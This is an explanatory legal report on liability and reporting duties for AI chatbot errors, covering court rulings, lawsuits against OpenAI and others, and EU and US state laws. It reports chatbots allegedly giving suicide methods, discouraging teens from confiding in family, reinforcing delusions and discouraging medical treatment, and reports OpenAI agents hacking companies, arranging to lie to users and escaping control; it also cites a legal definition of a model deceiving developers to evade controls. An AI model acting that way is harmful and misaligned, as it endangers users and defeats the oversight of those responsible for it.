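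The Hangzhou court then classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the user had to prove fault. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no single use against which to test its quality, that a false answer is not usually highly dangerous, and that the company cannot fully foresee or control the output. It also reasoned that stricter liability might hold back the industry. The argument about danger is weaker for medical questions than for questions about a campus.

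To avoid fault, a company must strictly screen out illegal and harmful content, warn users prominently about the chatbot's limits, and take the technical measures common in the industry to improve accuracy. When an answer affects a major interest, the company may have to show the warning at that moment. The company had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and beside the chat, and it used retrieval to reduce errors. The court found these measures sufficient. The user also failed to prove any loss, or that the wrong answer had affected the application. Neither side appealed.

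Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, describes the approach as strict on illegal content and transparency but "pragmatic on accuracy". A company whose chatbot is often wrong can still meet the third duty by following common practice, unless a claimant can show that better methods were already in normal use.

A court in Nanjing later ruled against Baidu, a Chinese search company. Its AI answer had said that Li Xiaoliang, a local lawyer, had received a three-year prison sentence, and displayed a photograph of him in his robes. Li complained repeatedly, but Baidu never fully removed the claim. According to Legal Daily's *【法治舆情】舆论关注“人工智能大模型名誉侵权第一案”* (2026), Baidu argued that hallucinations were unpredictable accidents of a young technology and that a neutral technology provider should not be liable for them.

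The court found Baidu at fault. It treated the company as the producer and publisher of the answer, with a higher duty to check it, because Baidu had combined the information and displayed it publicly. Li had asked for 150,000 yuan for lost working time, plus damages for distress. He received a written apology but no money, because the court considered that the technology was at an early stage and that Baidu had tried to correct the problem.

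Both courts required fault, so the rulings conflict less than their results suggest. The Hangzhou user claimed only a financial loss from an answer in a private chat, and could not prove the loss. Li proved damage to his reputation, which Chinese law protects more directly, and had told Baidu about the error. A company that has received a specific complaint can much less plausibly argue that it could not have foreseen the answer.

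### Invented facts under data protection law

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate for the purpose they use it for. People can ask a company to correct or erase false data about them, even if the company was not at fault and the error caused no financial loss. If the company refuses, they can complain to a regulator, which can order a correction or fine the company up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To get compensation, they must bring a separate claim and prove damage.

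The Austrian privacy group noyb has used this route twice against OpenAI. Its first complaint, in April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and that it could block answers containing the date only by also blocking other information about the person.

noyb filed the second complaint in March 2025 on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who had asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence. ChatGPT had made up the crime, but it got his home town and the number and sex of his children right, so the story clearly referred to him. ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI added web search, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model and that a general disclaimer does not make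 inaccurate data lawful.

In response to these complaints, OpenAI can fairly argue that correcting one answer is harder than editing a database, because a language model may have no stored record of a person's birthday and may instead generate a plausible date each time. But the person suffers the same harm whether the false date came from a database or a prediction, and a company that cannot correct its statements about people has a problem under a law that requires accuracy. The Munich publishers could not use this law because it protects only human beings.

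### Injuries and deaths

Plaintiffs in the most serious private cases allege that a chatbot was a defective product or that its maker failed to warn users of a known danger.

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI. That October, she sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. She alleged that Character Technologies had designed its characters to seem like real people, had drawn her son into sexual and emotionally dependent conversations, and had failed to warn families. The company said it took safety seriously and had added protections for teenagers. It also argued that the US Constitution protected the chatbot's output as speech. Google said it had played no part in building the app. In May 2025, the court allowed most of the claims to proceed,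 and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a California court over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help write a note. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules for conversations about self-harm. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It said the chatbot had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had had suicidal thoughts long before using it, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

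Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, filed the leading case about medical advice on 22 July 2026. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports his allegation that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a near-fatal pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. He accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence and putting engagement and profit before safety. OpenAI says ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals.

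David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington state, has also sued OpenAI. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medications and doses and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (October 2026). He went to hospital with mental health problems soon after he began consulting it. Both men's suits are recent, and their claims are still allegations.

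#### Whether a chatbot is a product

If a chatbot is a product, the claimant may be able to rely on strict liability, under which a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless. In California, a claimant can show either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. If the claim is about a missing warning, the claimant must show that the danger was known or knowable when the company supplied the product.

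American courts have been reluctant to apply these rules to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating mushrooms they had picked relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But the court distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It also suggested that faulty software might count as a product. A chatbot that identifies mushrooms from photographs provides information, as the book did, but people may also use it as a technical tool, as pilots use charts.

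In Garcia's case, Judge Anne Conway treated the app as a product where the alleged defect was in the app itself, such as the lack of an age check, but not where the complaint was about ideas expressed in the conversations. This distinction may be a problem for Winters, because his case depends largely on the content of ChatGPT's advice. He could argue that the defect was ChatGPT's failure to ask about dangerous symptoms, or the lack of a safeguard that would have sent him to a doctor.

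#### Whether its output is protected speech

The US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, and a court that orders damages is using government power. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, even if no human had written them. The argument has some force, because a state that could freely punish chatbot answers could control what millions of people read about politics or health.

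Garcia's lawyers answered that a chatbot has no ideas to express and chooses words by calculation. Conway was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that early stage, which left the question open. The Munich court accepted that Google could rely on freedom of expression but gave it little weight, partly because the opinion came from an algorithm and not from anyone's conviction. Even if American courts decide that chatbot output is speech, companies could still face some claims, since speech can be defamatory or fraudulent.

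#### Whether the answer caused the injury

Winters will have to show that he would have sought treatment sooner without ChatGPT's answer, and that earlier treatment would have spared him at least some of the harm. The complete conversation can help him prove the first point, especially if he wrote that he was about to see a doctor and then changed his mind. He will need medical evidence to prove the second.

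Suicide cases are harder because courts have often treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal link between earlier wrongdoing and the death. Families argue that the danger was foreseeable, since companies train their chatbots to recognise it. A user's history of suicidal thoughts does not automatically defeat a claim. In California, the company's conduct must have been a substantial factor in the harm, but it need not have been the only cause.

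Scientific evidence that chatbots raise a risk may still not win an individual case. Suppose two in every 10,000 people would have a crisis without a chatbot and three in 10,000 do with one. The chatbot then accounts for

(3 − 2) ÷ 3 ≈ 33 per cent

of the crises among its users. If a claimant had no other evidence, the chance that the chatbot caused their own crisis would be about one in three, short of the "more likely than not" that civil courts normally require. Every claimant in that position would lose, even though the company had caused a third of the cases.

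### What lawsuits expose and settlements hide

American courts can order a company to hand over relevant internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. In a case like Winters's, these might include tests of the chatbot's medical advice, earlier complaints about similar answers, and warnings from staff. The Raines' complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm content. If the company's records confirm this, the system did detect the danger, and discovery could establish what happened next.

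Courts can also order companies to hand over ordinary users' conversations in discovery. In a copyright case by the New York Times and other publishers, a court ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, despite the company's objections about users' privacy. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a dangerous answer, a random sample of that size would include about 2,000 such conversations. But the publishers obtained the conversations to look for copied articles, and court rules restrict what else they can do with them.

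The public often sees little of this evidence. Courts routinely issue protective orders that keep trade secrets and personal information confidential, and documents usually become public only when someone files them openly or uses them at trial. Internal messages from Meta became public through a state's lawsuit. Private claimants may also lack the money or expertise to use discovery well. Walters had no expert evidence to counter OpenAI's.

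A settlement can end discovery before the important documents come out. Character Technologies and Google did not publish the terms of their settlement with Garcia, and no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused her son's death. Protective orders commonly require the parties to return or destroy confidential documents when a case ends, so the next family to sue may have to request the same records. Garcia's original complaint and Conway's ruling remain public.

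A family may reasonably settle to receive compensation sooner, avoid the risk of losing on causation and keep a child's most private conversations out of court. The company may settle to avoid an expensive trial, even if it thinks it would win. A confidential settlement is therefore weak evidence that the company was hiding errors, though it may well prevent others from learning about them.

### The EU's new rules on defective products

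The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, settles part of the dispute over software by counting it as a product, even when people use it online. The developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The Directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026.

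Chatbots already on the market generally stay under the old rules, which date from 1985. A substantial modification, including one made by a software update, can turn an existing product into a new one. Because companies update chatbots so often, courts may have to decide which updates are substantial.

An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the company presented the product, how people could foreseeably use it and whether it continues to learn. A warning can therefore affect what users are entitled to expect, but the company cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use.

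The Directive also limits the kinds of damage that count:

| Example | Is this kind of damage covered? |
|---|---|
| Kidney failure after a chatbot misidentifies a mushroom | Yes, as personal injury |
| A psychological illness that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Loss of private files to malware in a package that a chatbot recommended | Yes, unless the files were for professional use |
| A refused air fare refund or an invented loan condition | No, these are purely financial losses |
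| A false accusation of murder | Not by itself |

Even when someone is physically injured, the company may argue that its chatbot supplied information, which the Directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's top court ruled similarly under the old rules, holding that bad advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic skin reaction. A claimant could reply that a chatbot's software produces the answer itself, whereas a newspaper only carries advice that somebody else has written, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction of the product. The Directive does not settle the question.

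#### Evidence the company holds

The new rules on evidence may help claimants as much as the definition of software does. Someone in France who made a claim like Winters's about a chatbot released in 2027 would first have to present enough facts and evidence, such as the conversation and medical records, to make the claim plausible. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of that version on similar symptoms. The court would have to limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and protect trade secrets. The company could also ask for evidence from the claimant.

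If the company failed to disclose the evidence, the court would presume the chatbot was defective. The claimant would still have to prove the injury and, normally, that the defect caused it. The company could try to rebut the presumption, but that would be difficult without its own test results. The British Columbia tribunal reasoned similarly when Air Canada gave no evidence of what its bereavement fare would have been. It assumed the missing evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted Moffatt's figure.

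Courts must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. They must presume causation if the claimant has proved a defect and the injury is of a kind that typically results from it. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

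The duty to disclose applies only to evidence that the company has. The preamble allows a court to make the company compile or organise existing records, so OpenAI might have to extract the relevant complaints from a large database. But a company that had never tested its chatbot on symptoms of a blood clot would have no results to withhold, so the presumption for withholding evidence would not apply. The claimant would have to rely on one of the other presumptions, or commission tests of a chatbot that the company might already have changed or withdrawn.

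## Government lawsuits over what companies said about safety

Someone injured by a chatbot's answer must usually prove that the answer caused the injury. But an American state can sue a company over what it told the public about its chatbot without proving that any particular user was harmed. At least ten states have sued OpenAI since June 2026, mostly under laws that allow such suits.

### What counts as deception

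The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Under the federal test, a company deceives people if what it says or leaves out is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point that would affect the consumer's choice. The government doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead anyone, so a state can win without showing that the company knew about its errors and downplayed them.

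The test can apply to a company that stays silent about a known error, even where no law requires companies to report errors. Suppose a company advertises its chatbot for checking whether two medicines are safe together, and its own tests show that the chatbot misses one dangerous combination in ten. Even if every sentence in the advertisement is true, a reasonable customer would take it to mean that the chatbot does the job reliably, and would want to know about the failures before relying on it.

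A company is harder to call deceptive if it has made no relevant claim. In 1984 the FTC decided that International Harvester, a tractor maker, had treated farmers unfairly by failing to warn them about a rare fuel hazard, but that its silence had not deceived them. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. States often allege both deception and unfairness for this reason.

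A company also needs evidence for a specific factual claim before making it, so it can't defend the claim by saying that it never checked. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold an AI "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting liability and agreed to warn past subscribers about the service's limits.

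Vague safety claims are harder to challenge than specific ones. When Texas questioned the hallucination rate advertised by Pieces Technologies, it could ask how the company had calculated the number. A company that says only that its chatbot is "safe" can reply that it meant safer than before, or safe for most people. Courts also tend to excuse "puffery", meaning boasts so general that no reasonable buyer would rely on them. Publishing a precise error rate may therefore carry more legal risk than making a general claim about safety.

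### The attorneys general's letter

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, about sycophantic and delusional answers. The attorneys general linked chatbots to at least six deaths, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*, and warned that existing state laws might apply.

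According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, they asked companies to test for these answers, publish the results, keep a warning permanently on the screen where users type, and set out how they would recall a faulty model. They also asked companies to accept independent outside audits, which state and federal regulators could review, and to let academics and civil society groups evaluate models before release without facing retaliation.

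Only the companies can see the conversations behind their published figures, a problem that outside audits would address. An auditor could, for example, have checked the rates behind OpenAI's claim of a 65 per cent drop in substandard replies about suicide and self-harm. The value of an audit would depend on whether the auditor could choose the sample and read the conversations, or had to accept the company's selection and grading.

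The attorneys general also asked companies to directly notify users who had been exposed to potentially harmful sycophantic or delusional answers, much as they would after a data breach. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to contact the people who received harmful advice from the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, in addition to publishing its general explanation.

The comparison with data breaches is useful but imperfect. After a breach, a company can often tell whose records the intruder reached. To find everyone who received a harmful answer, it would have to use classifiers to search private conversations, and these miss some cases and wrongly flag many others. A person in the middle of a delusion might also read a notice about the harmful answer as proof of a conspiracy. These problems are smaller for a simple factual error, such as a wrong drug dose, which the company can search for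 in its logs.

OpenAI said it was reviewing the letter, shared the attorneys general's concerns and was improving ChatGPT's ability to recognise distress. Perplexity said it led the industry in making AI more accurate. Google, Meta and Microsoft declined to comment. In the replies ConsumerAffairs reported, no company agreed to the audits or the notices. The attorneys general had asked companies to commit to these and the other changes by 16 January 2026.

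The letter was not binding, but it makes it harder for the companies that received it to claim later that they did not know about the danger. Florida and West Virginia signed it, as did Iowa (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025). All three states have since sued OpenAI.

### Florida's case

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* (2026). In a press release, the Florida Attorney General accused the company of having "actively downplayed" dangerous errors. The Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims, including deception, unfairness, negligence, defective design and fraud.

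Florida objects to several kinds of statement:

| What OpenAI or Altman said | Florida's main evidence against it | Difficulty for Florida |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" | Deaths of young users, tests by researchers posing as teenagers, and the lack of age checks | "Safe" has no agreed measure |
| Safety is "core to our mission" | Allegedly rushed testing of GPT-4o | The statement describes an aim |
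| GPT-5 is like a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" | Errors about news, law and tax | A court may treat it as a boast |
| ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on certain data tasks | None about those tasks | The claim is testable, but Florida offers no test |

The promise about teenagers is probably Florida's strongest example, because a parent could easily rely on it. But Florida must show that the promise was misleading when OpenAI made it, and the complaint doesn't give the post's date. In one test Florida cites, published by the Center for Countering Digital Hate in August 2025, researchers posing as teenagers typically received a brief warning followed by detailed plans for drug use, extreme diets or self-injury. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month, so that test can't show how well a later version protected teenagers.

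Florida also objects that OpenAI's advertisements do not mention that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The advertisements show it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm, price products for a family tamale business and manage people's healthcare. OpenAI can answer that ChatGPT displays a notice about mistakes, which helped the company defeat Mark Walters's defamation claim. But a later warning does not automatically cure a misleading advertisement. The notice also does not cover the dangers that Florida says OpenAI never warned about, such as ChatGPT volunteering suggestions about self-harm or violence.

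Florida overstates some of its evidence. It cites the European Broadcasting Union's finding as if 45 per cent of answers about news contained errors, although only 20 per cent had significant problems with accuracy.

#### What OpenAI allegedly knew

Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 to show that the company knew the risks. OpenAI wrote that, when given unsafe input, the model might produce undesirable content "such as giving advice on committing crimes". This is good evidence that it did know. It is also evidence that OpenAI disclosed the risk, although a parent reading an advertisement would be unlikely to have read the technical report.

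Florida alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of GPT-4o up to the day before Google released a competing model, cut months of safety testing to one week, and went ahead after Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. It also quotes members of OpenAI's preparedness team, who later described the testing as "squeezed". If OpenAI was telling the public at the time that it tested its models thoroughly, proof of these allegations could contradict that specific claim. Florida takes most of these details from news reports, so it will need documents or witnesses to establish them.

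Other evidence is much weaker. Florida quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. He was expressing a fear about future machines, and the remark isn't evidence that he knew ChatGPT would give a teenager dangerous advice. The complaint also contains no internal test with a higher error rate than OpenAI published. Florida's accusation that the company downplayed errors therefore rests mainly on the contrast between confident advertising and known weaknesses.

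#### What Florida wants

Florida wants a court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn about them. It also wants OpenAI to obtain parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13. The state seeks damages and civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, a term that covers conduct the company "knew or should have known" was unfair or deceptive. Florida does not specifically ask for an outside audit or regular reports of errors.

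The size of any penalty would depend heavily on how the court counted violations. If ten advertisements counted as ten violations, the maximum would be $100,000. If misleading each of a million users counted separately, it would be

1,000,000 × $10,000 = $10 billion

Florida says that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state, but the complaint doesn't specify how to count violations.

On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply before a trial. Digital Policy Alert (2026), which tracks technology regulation, lists the request as still under deliberation.

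### The eight suits of October 2026

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

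The suits rely on slightly different laws. Nebraska alleges that OpenAI misled the public into thinking ChatGPT was safe, and it is suing under two consumer protection statutes and a law on the design of online services for children (KVSH, *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026).

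OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, including parental controls, break reminders and a version for teenagers. It also said that no system could be perfect. According to the company, ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, those under 18 need a parent's permission, and nearly nine in ten teenage users rely on it for learning, information, skills or productivity.

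OpenAI's safeguards are a good answer to the more sweeping accusations. JB McCuskey, West Virginia's attorney general, said there were "no guardrails" for conversations about suicide, school shootings or self-harm, which is hard to reconcile with safeguards OpenAI had introduced two months earlier. However, the Youth AI Safety Institute's disputed test of the alerts to parents gives some reason to doubt that the safeguards work as well as OpenAI implies.

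The figures on teenagers' use are less relevant. The average of under 15 minutes a day is consistent with a small number of teenagers spending hours a day in dangerous conversations. A product could also be unsafe for some people even if most use it for homework.

The attorneys general also cited OpenAI's admissions that its agents had hacked into companies and arranged ways to lie to users (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Those incidents are mostly separate from what ChatGPT tells a teenager. The states' use of these admissions, together with Florida's use of the GPT-4 report, gives companies a reason to worry that publishing a fault will help somebody sue them. Courts could reduce that worry by imposing smaller penalties on companies that disclose faults promptly.

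### Suits over a shooting and over AI agents

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026 over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge. On 10 February, the attacker killed eight people, including five children aged 11 to 13, and wounded 27, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026). OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025 without alerting the police. Altman apologised in April for not alerting them, CP24 (2026) reports.

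This dispute centres on what OpenAI failed to tell the police, while the American states focus mainly on what it told customers. Before the province sued, the lawyer Lee wrote in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that its legal theory was new and the obstacles were real. If the case depends on negligence, the province will probably have to show that OpenAI had a legal duty to warn, and that a warning in June 2025 would have enabled the police to prevent an attack nearly eight months later. OpenAI's apology doesn't settle either point.

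California's suit against OpenAI concerns autonomous agents rather than chatbot answers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. A promise of constant oversight is easier to test than a promise of safety, because records should show who was watching and what they saw. California also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but, when subpoenaed, refused to provide details of every incident it knew about. OpenAI had published only 19 incidents by mid-October, though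 the two totals may count different kinds of events.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. It asked how the companies test for harm to children before release and monitor for it afterwards, what they tell users and parents about the risks, and how they make money from keeping users engaged.

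These questions cover what outsiders don't know. The FTC can compel answers without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and because it asked several competitors at once, the answers could allow a fairer comparison than a lawsuit against one of them. But the FTC must keep much of what companies send it confidential, so the public may see only combined findings.

The FTC's inquiry into companion chatbots has no fixed deadline. In December 2020 the FTC sent similar orders to nine social media and video companies, and it published its report in September 2024. At the same pace, the chatbot report would appear in about June 2029. The FTC could also open individual cases based on what it learns, without waiting for a report.

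### What the suits can achieve

Unlike most private claimants, attorneys general can demand documents before suing and can seek penalties without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Suing over advertisements also largely avoids the dispute about whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, because the US Constitution doesn't protect misleading commercial advertising.

A court order is normally limited to the conduct in the case. If OpenAI lost over a claim that ChatGPT was safe for teenagers, it might comply by removing the claim or adding a warning, without making ChatGPT safer or disclosing how often it fails. Claims of unfair design could lead to stronger orders, but such claims are harder to prove because the state must show substantial injury and answer arguments about ChatGPT's benefits.

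A settlement can include terms that a judge might not order. Pieces agreed to explain how it calculated any future accuracy figure, and DoNotPay agreed to warn its past customers. OpenAI could agree to publish its rate of unsafe replies, let an outside auditor check that rate and notify affected users. The states would have to ask for these terms and then find experts to check that the company complied.

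These lawsuits are also slow. In 2023, 42 attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta over its social media services. Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state in August 2026, according to Levy. On a similar timetable, the October suits would end in 2029. Many of the conversations that Florida describes involved GPT-4o, and OpenAI had already moved to the GPT-5 models when Florida sued. The company can change ChatGPT many times before a court decides whether an old version was safe, though a temporary injunction would shorten the wait.

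OpenAI also objects to being treated differently from its competitors, and says it wants to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The objection has some merit, because an order against OpenAI wouldn't protect people using other chatbots, and a teenager annoyed by ChatGPT's new limits could switch to a service with weaker ones. A competitor that publishes less about its failures might also attract less attention from prosecutors.

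Still, a deception case has to concern a particular company's statements. The states have some reason to begin with OpenAI, since ChatGPT has nearly half of the American market, according to their lawsuits. States have also pursued other AI companies, as Texas did with Pieces. OpenAI can fairly ask for the same rules to apply to everyone, but that wouldn't excuse it if it had misled its own customers. Meta's settlement also suggests that a case against one company can affect the rest. The settlement's safety measures applied only to Meta, which then quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones.

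## Existing duties to report errors to regulators and investors

Florida based much of its case against OpenAI on news reports, because no American law had required the company to tell the state about ChatGPT's errors. Reporting laws can give authorities that information without a lawsuit. Several now apply to AI companies, but most concern high-risk uses or catastrophes, so a company could comply with all of them without ever reporting an ordinary chatbot error.

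### The EU AI Act

The AI Act imposes two duties to report a "serious incident". Article 73 applies to AI systems used for high-risk purposes, such as ranking job applicants, assessing borrowers or sorting emergency calls. Article 55 applies to the most powerful general-purpose models, whatever people use them for.

An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The system need not have malfunctioned, so an accurate but dangerous answer could qualify. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the definition excludes near misses.

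Suppose a fire service starts using a new chatbot in 2028 to sort emergency calls. The chatbot ranks a house fire as minor, and somebody dies. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider would have to report the death as soon as it suspected that the chatbot had contributed, and within ten days of learning of the death. The limit is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for most other incidents. The provider could send an incomplete report first. It would also have to investigate, and to tell the authorities before altering the chatbot in a way that might obscure the cause.

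The provider would normally report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, changed this for companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model. They must usually report to the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, which then informs a national authority. If OpenAI had supplied the fire service's chatbot, it would report to the AI Office, whereas a software firm that had licensed OpenAI's model would report to the national authority.

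The July amendment also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. It did not change Article 73's own starting date of 2 August 2026. But until the classification rules apply, Article 73 probably covers no systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the obligations for high-risk systems as postponed to the later dates. Even then, most systems already on the market will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly.

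The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, which does not cover incidents under Article 55 (European Commission, 2025). The Commission's page about the draft lists public trust among the aims of the new duty. But companies report to authorities, and Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has a mandate to combine or publish the reports.

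#### The duty that covers ChatGPT's model

Most chatbots on general sale have no high-risk use, so Article 55 matters more for them. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The article has applied to newly released models since August 2025, and the July amendment did not postpone it.

Providers of these models must track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Commission has published a form for these reports and says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That should make companies less afraid to report, although the facts in a report could still help someone who later sues.

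Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that if a duty has no fixed deadline, there is no moment at which a company breaks it. The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines. Signatories have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, including mental health. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code in 2025. Meta declined, so it must comply with Article 55 of the Act but not with the code's deadlines.

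The code also defines near misses but leaves the provider to judge whether one matters enough to act on. According to Schwab and colleagues, the AI Office is more likely to learn of a near miss through an update to the provider's safety documents than through an incident report.

All these deadlines start when the company becomes aware of a problem, so a company that never learns that a user went to hospital has nothing to report. The Act and the code require companies to monitor their systems after release, but Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither specifies how to analyse the data. Two companies with equally dangerous chatbots could therefore send very different numbers of reports, and the company that checked its data more thoroughly would appear worse.

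### State laws on the most powerful models

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers", which have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that count:

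- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

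A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also play one of a few roles, such as helping to make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, no single incident would meet the threshold. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with 35 people killed or wounded, would also fall below it.

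The state exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary without identifying details.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident. An earlier version set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have 72 hours to report an incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The shorter deadline means catastrophes will be reported sooner, but it does not expand the range of chatbot errors the law covers.

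Illinois's SB 315 is a similar law that also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to do so. An auditor might discover that a company had failed to report something, and none of the other laws described here provides for such a check. But the audits cover compliance with a law about catastrophes, so they would not normally measure how often a chatbot hallucinates.

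### California's companion-chatbot law

SB 243, also in force since January 2026, is the only one of these state laws that deals directly with what a chatbot tells its users. It covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service. That clearly includes Character.AI and may include ChatGPT, which many people use for companionship, though OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant.

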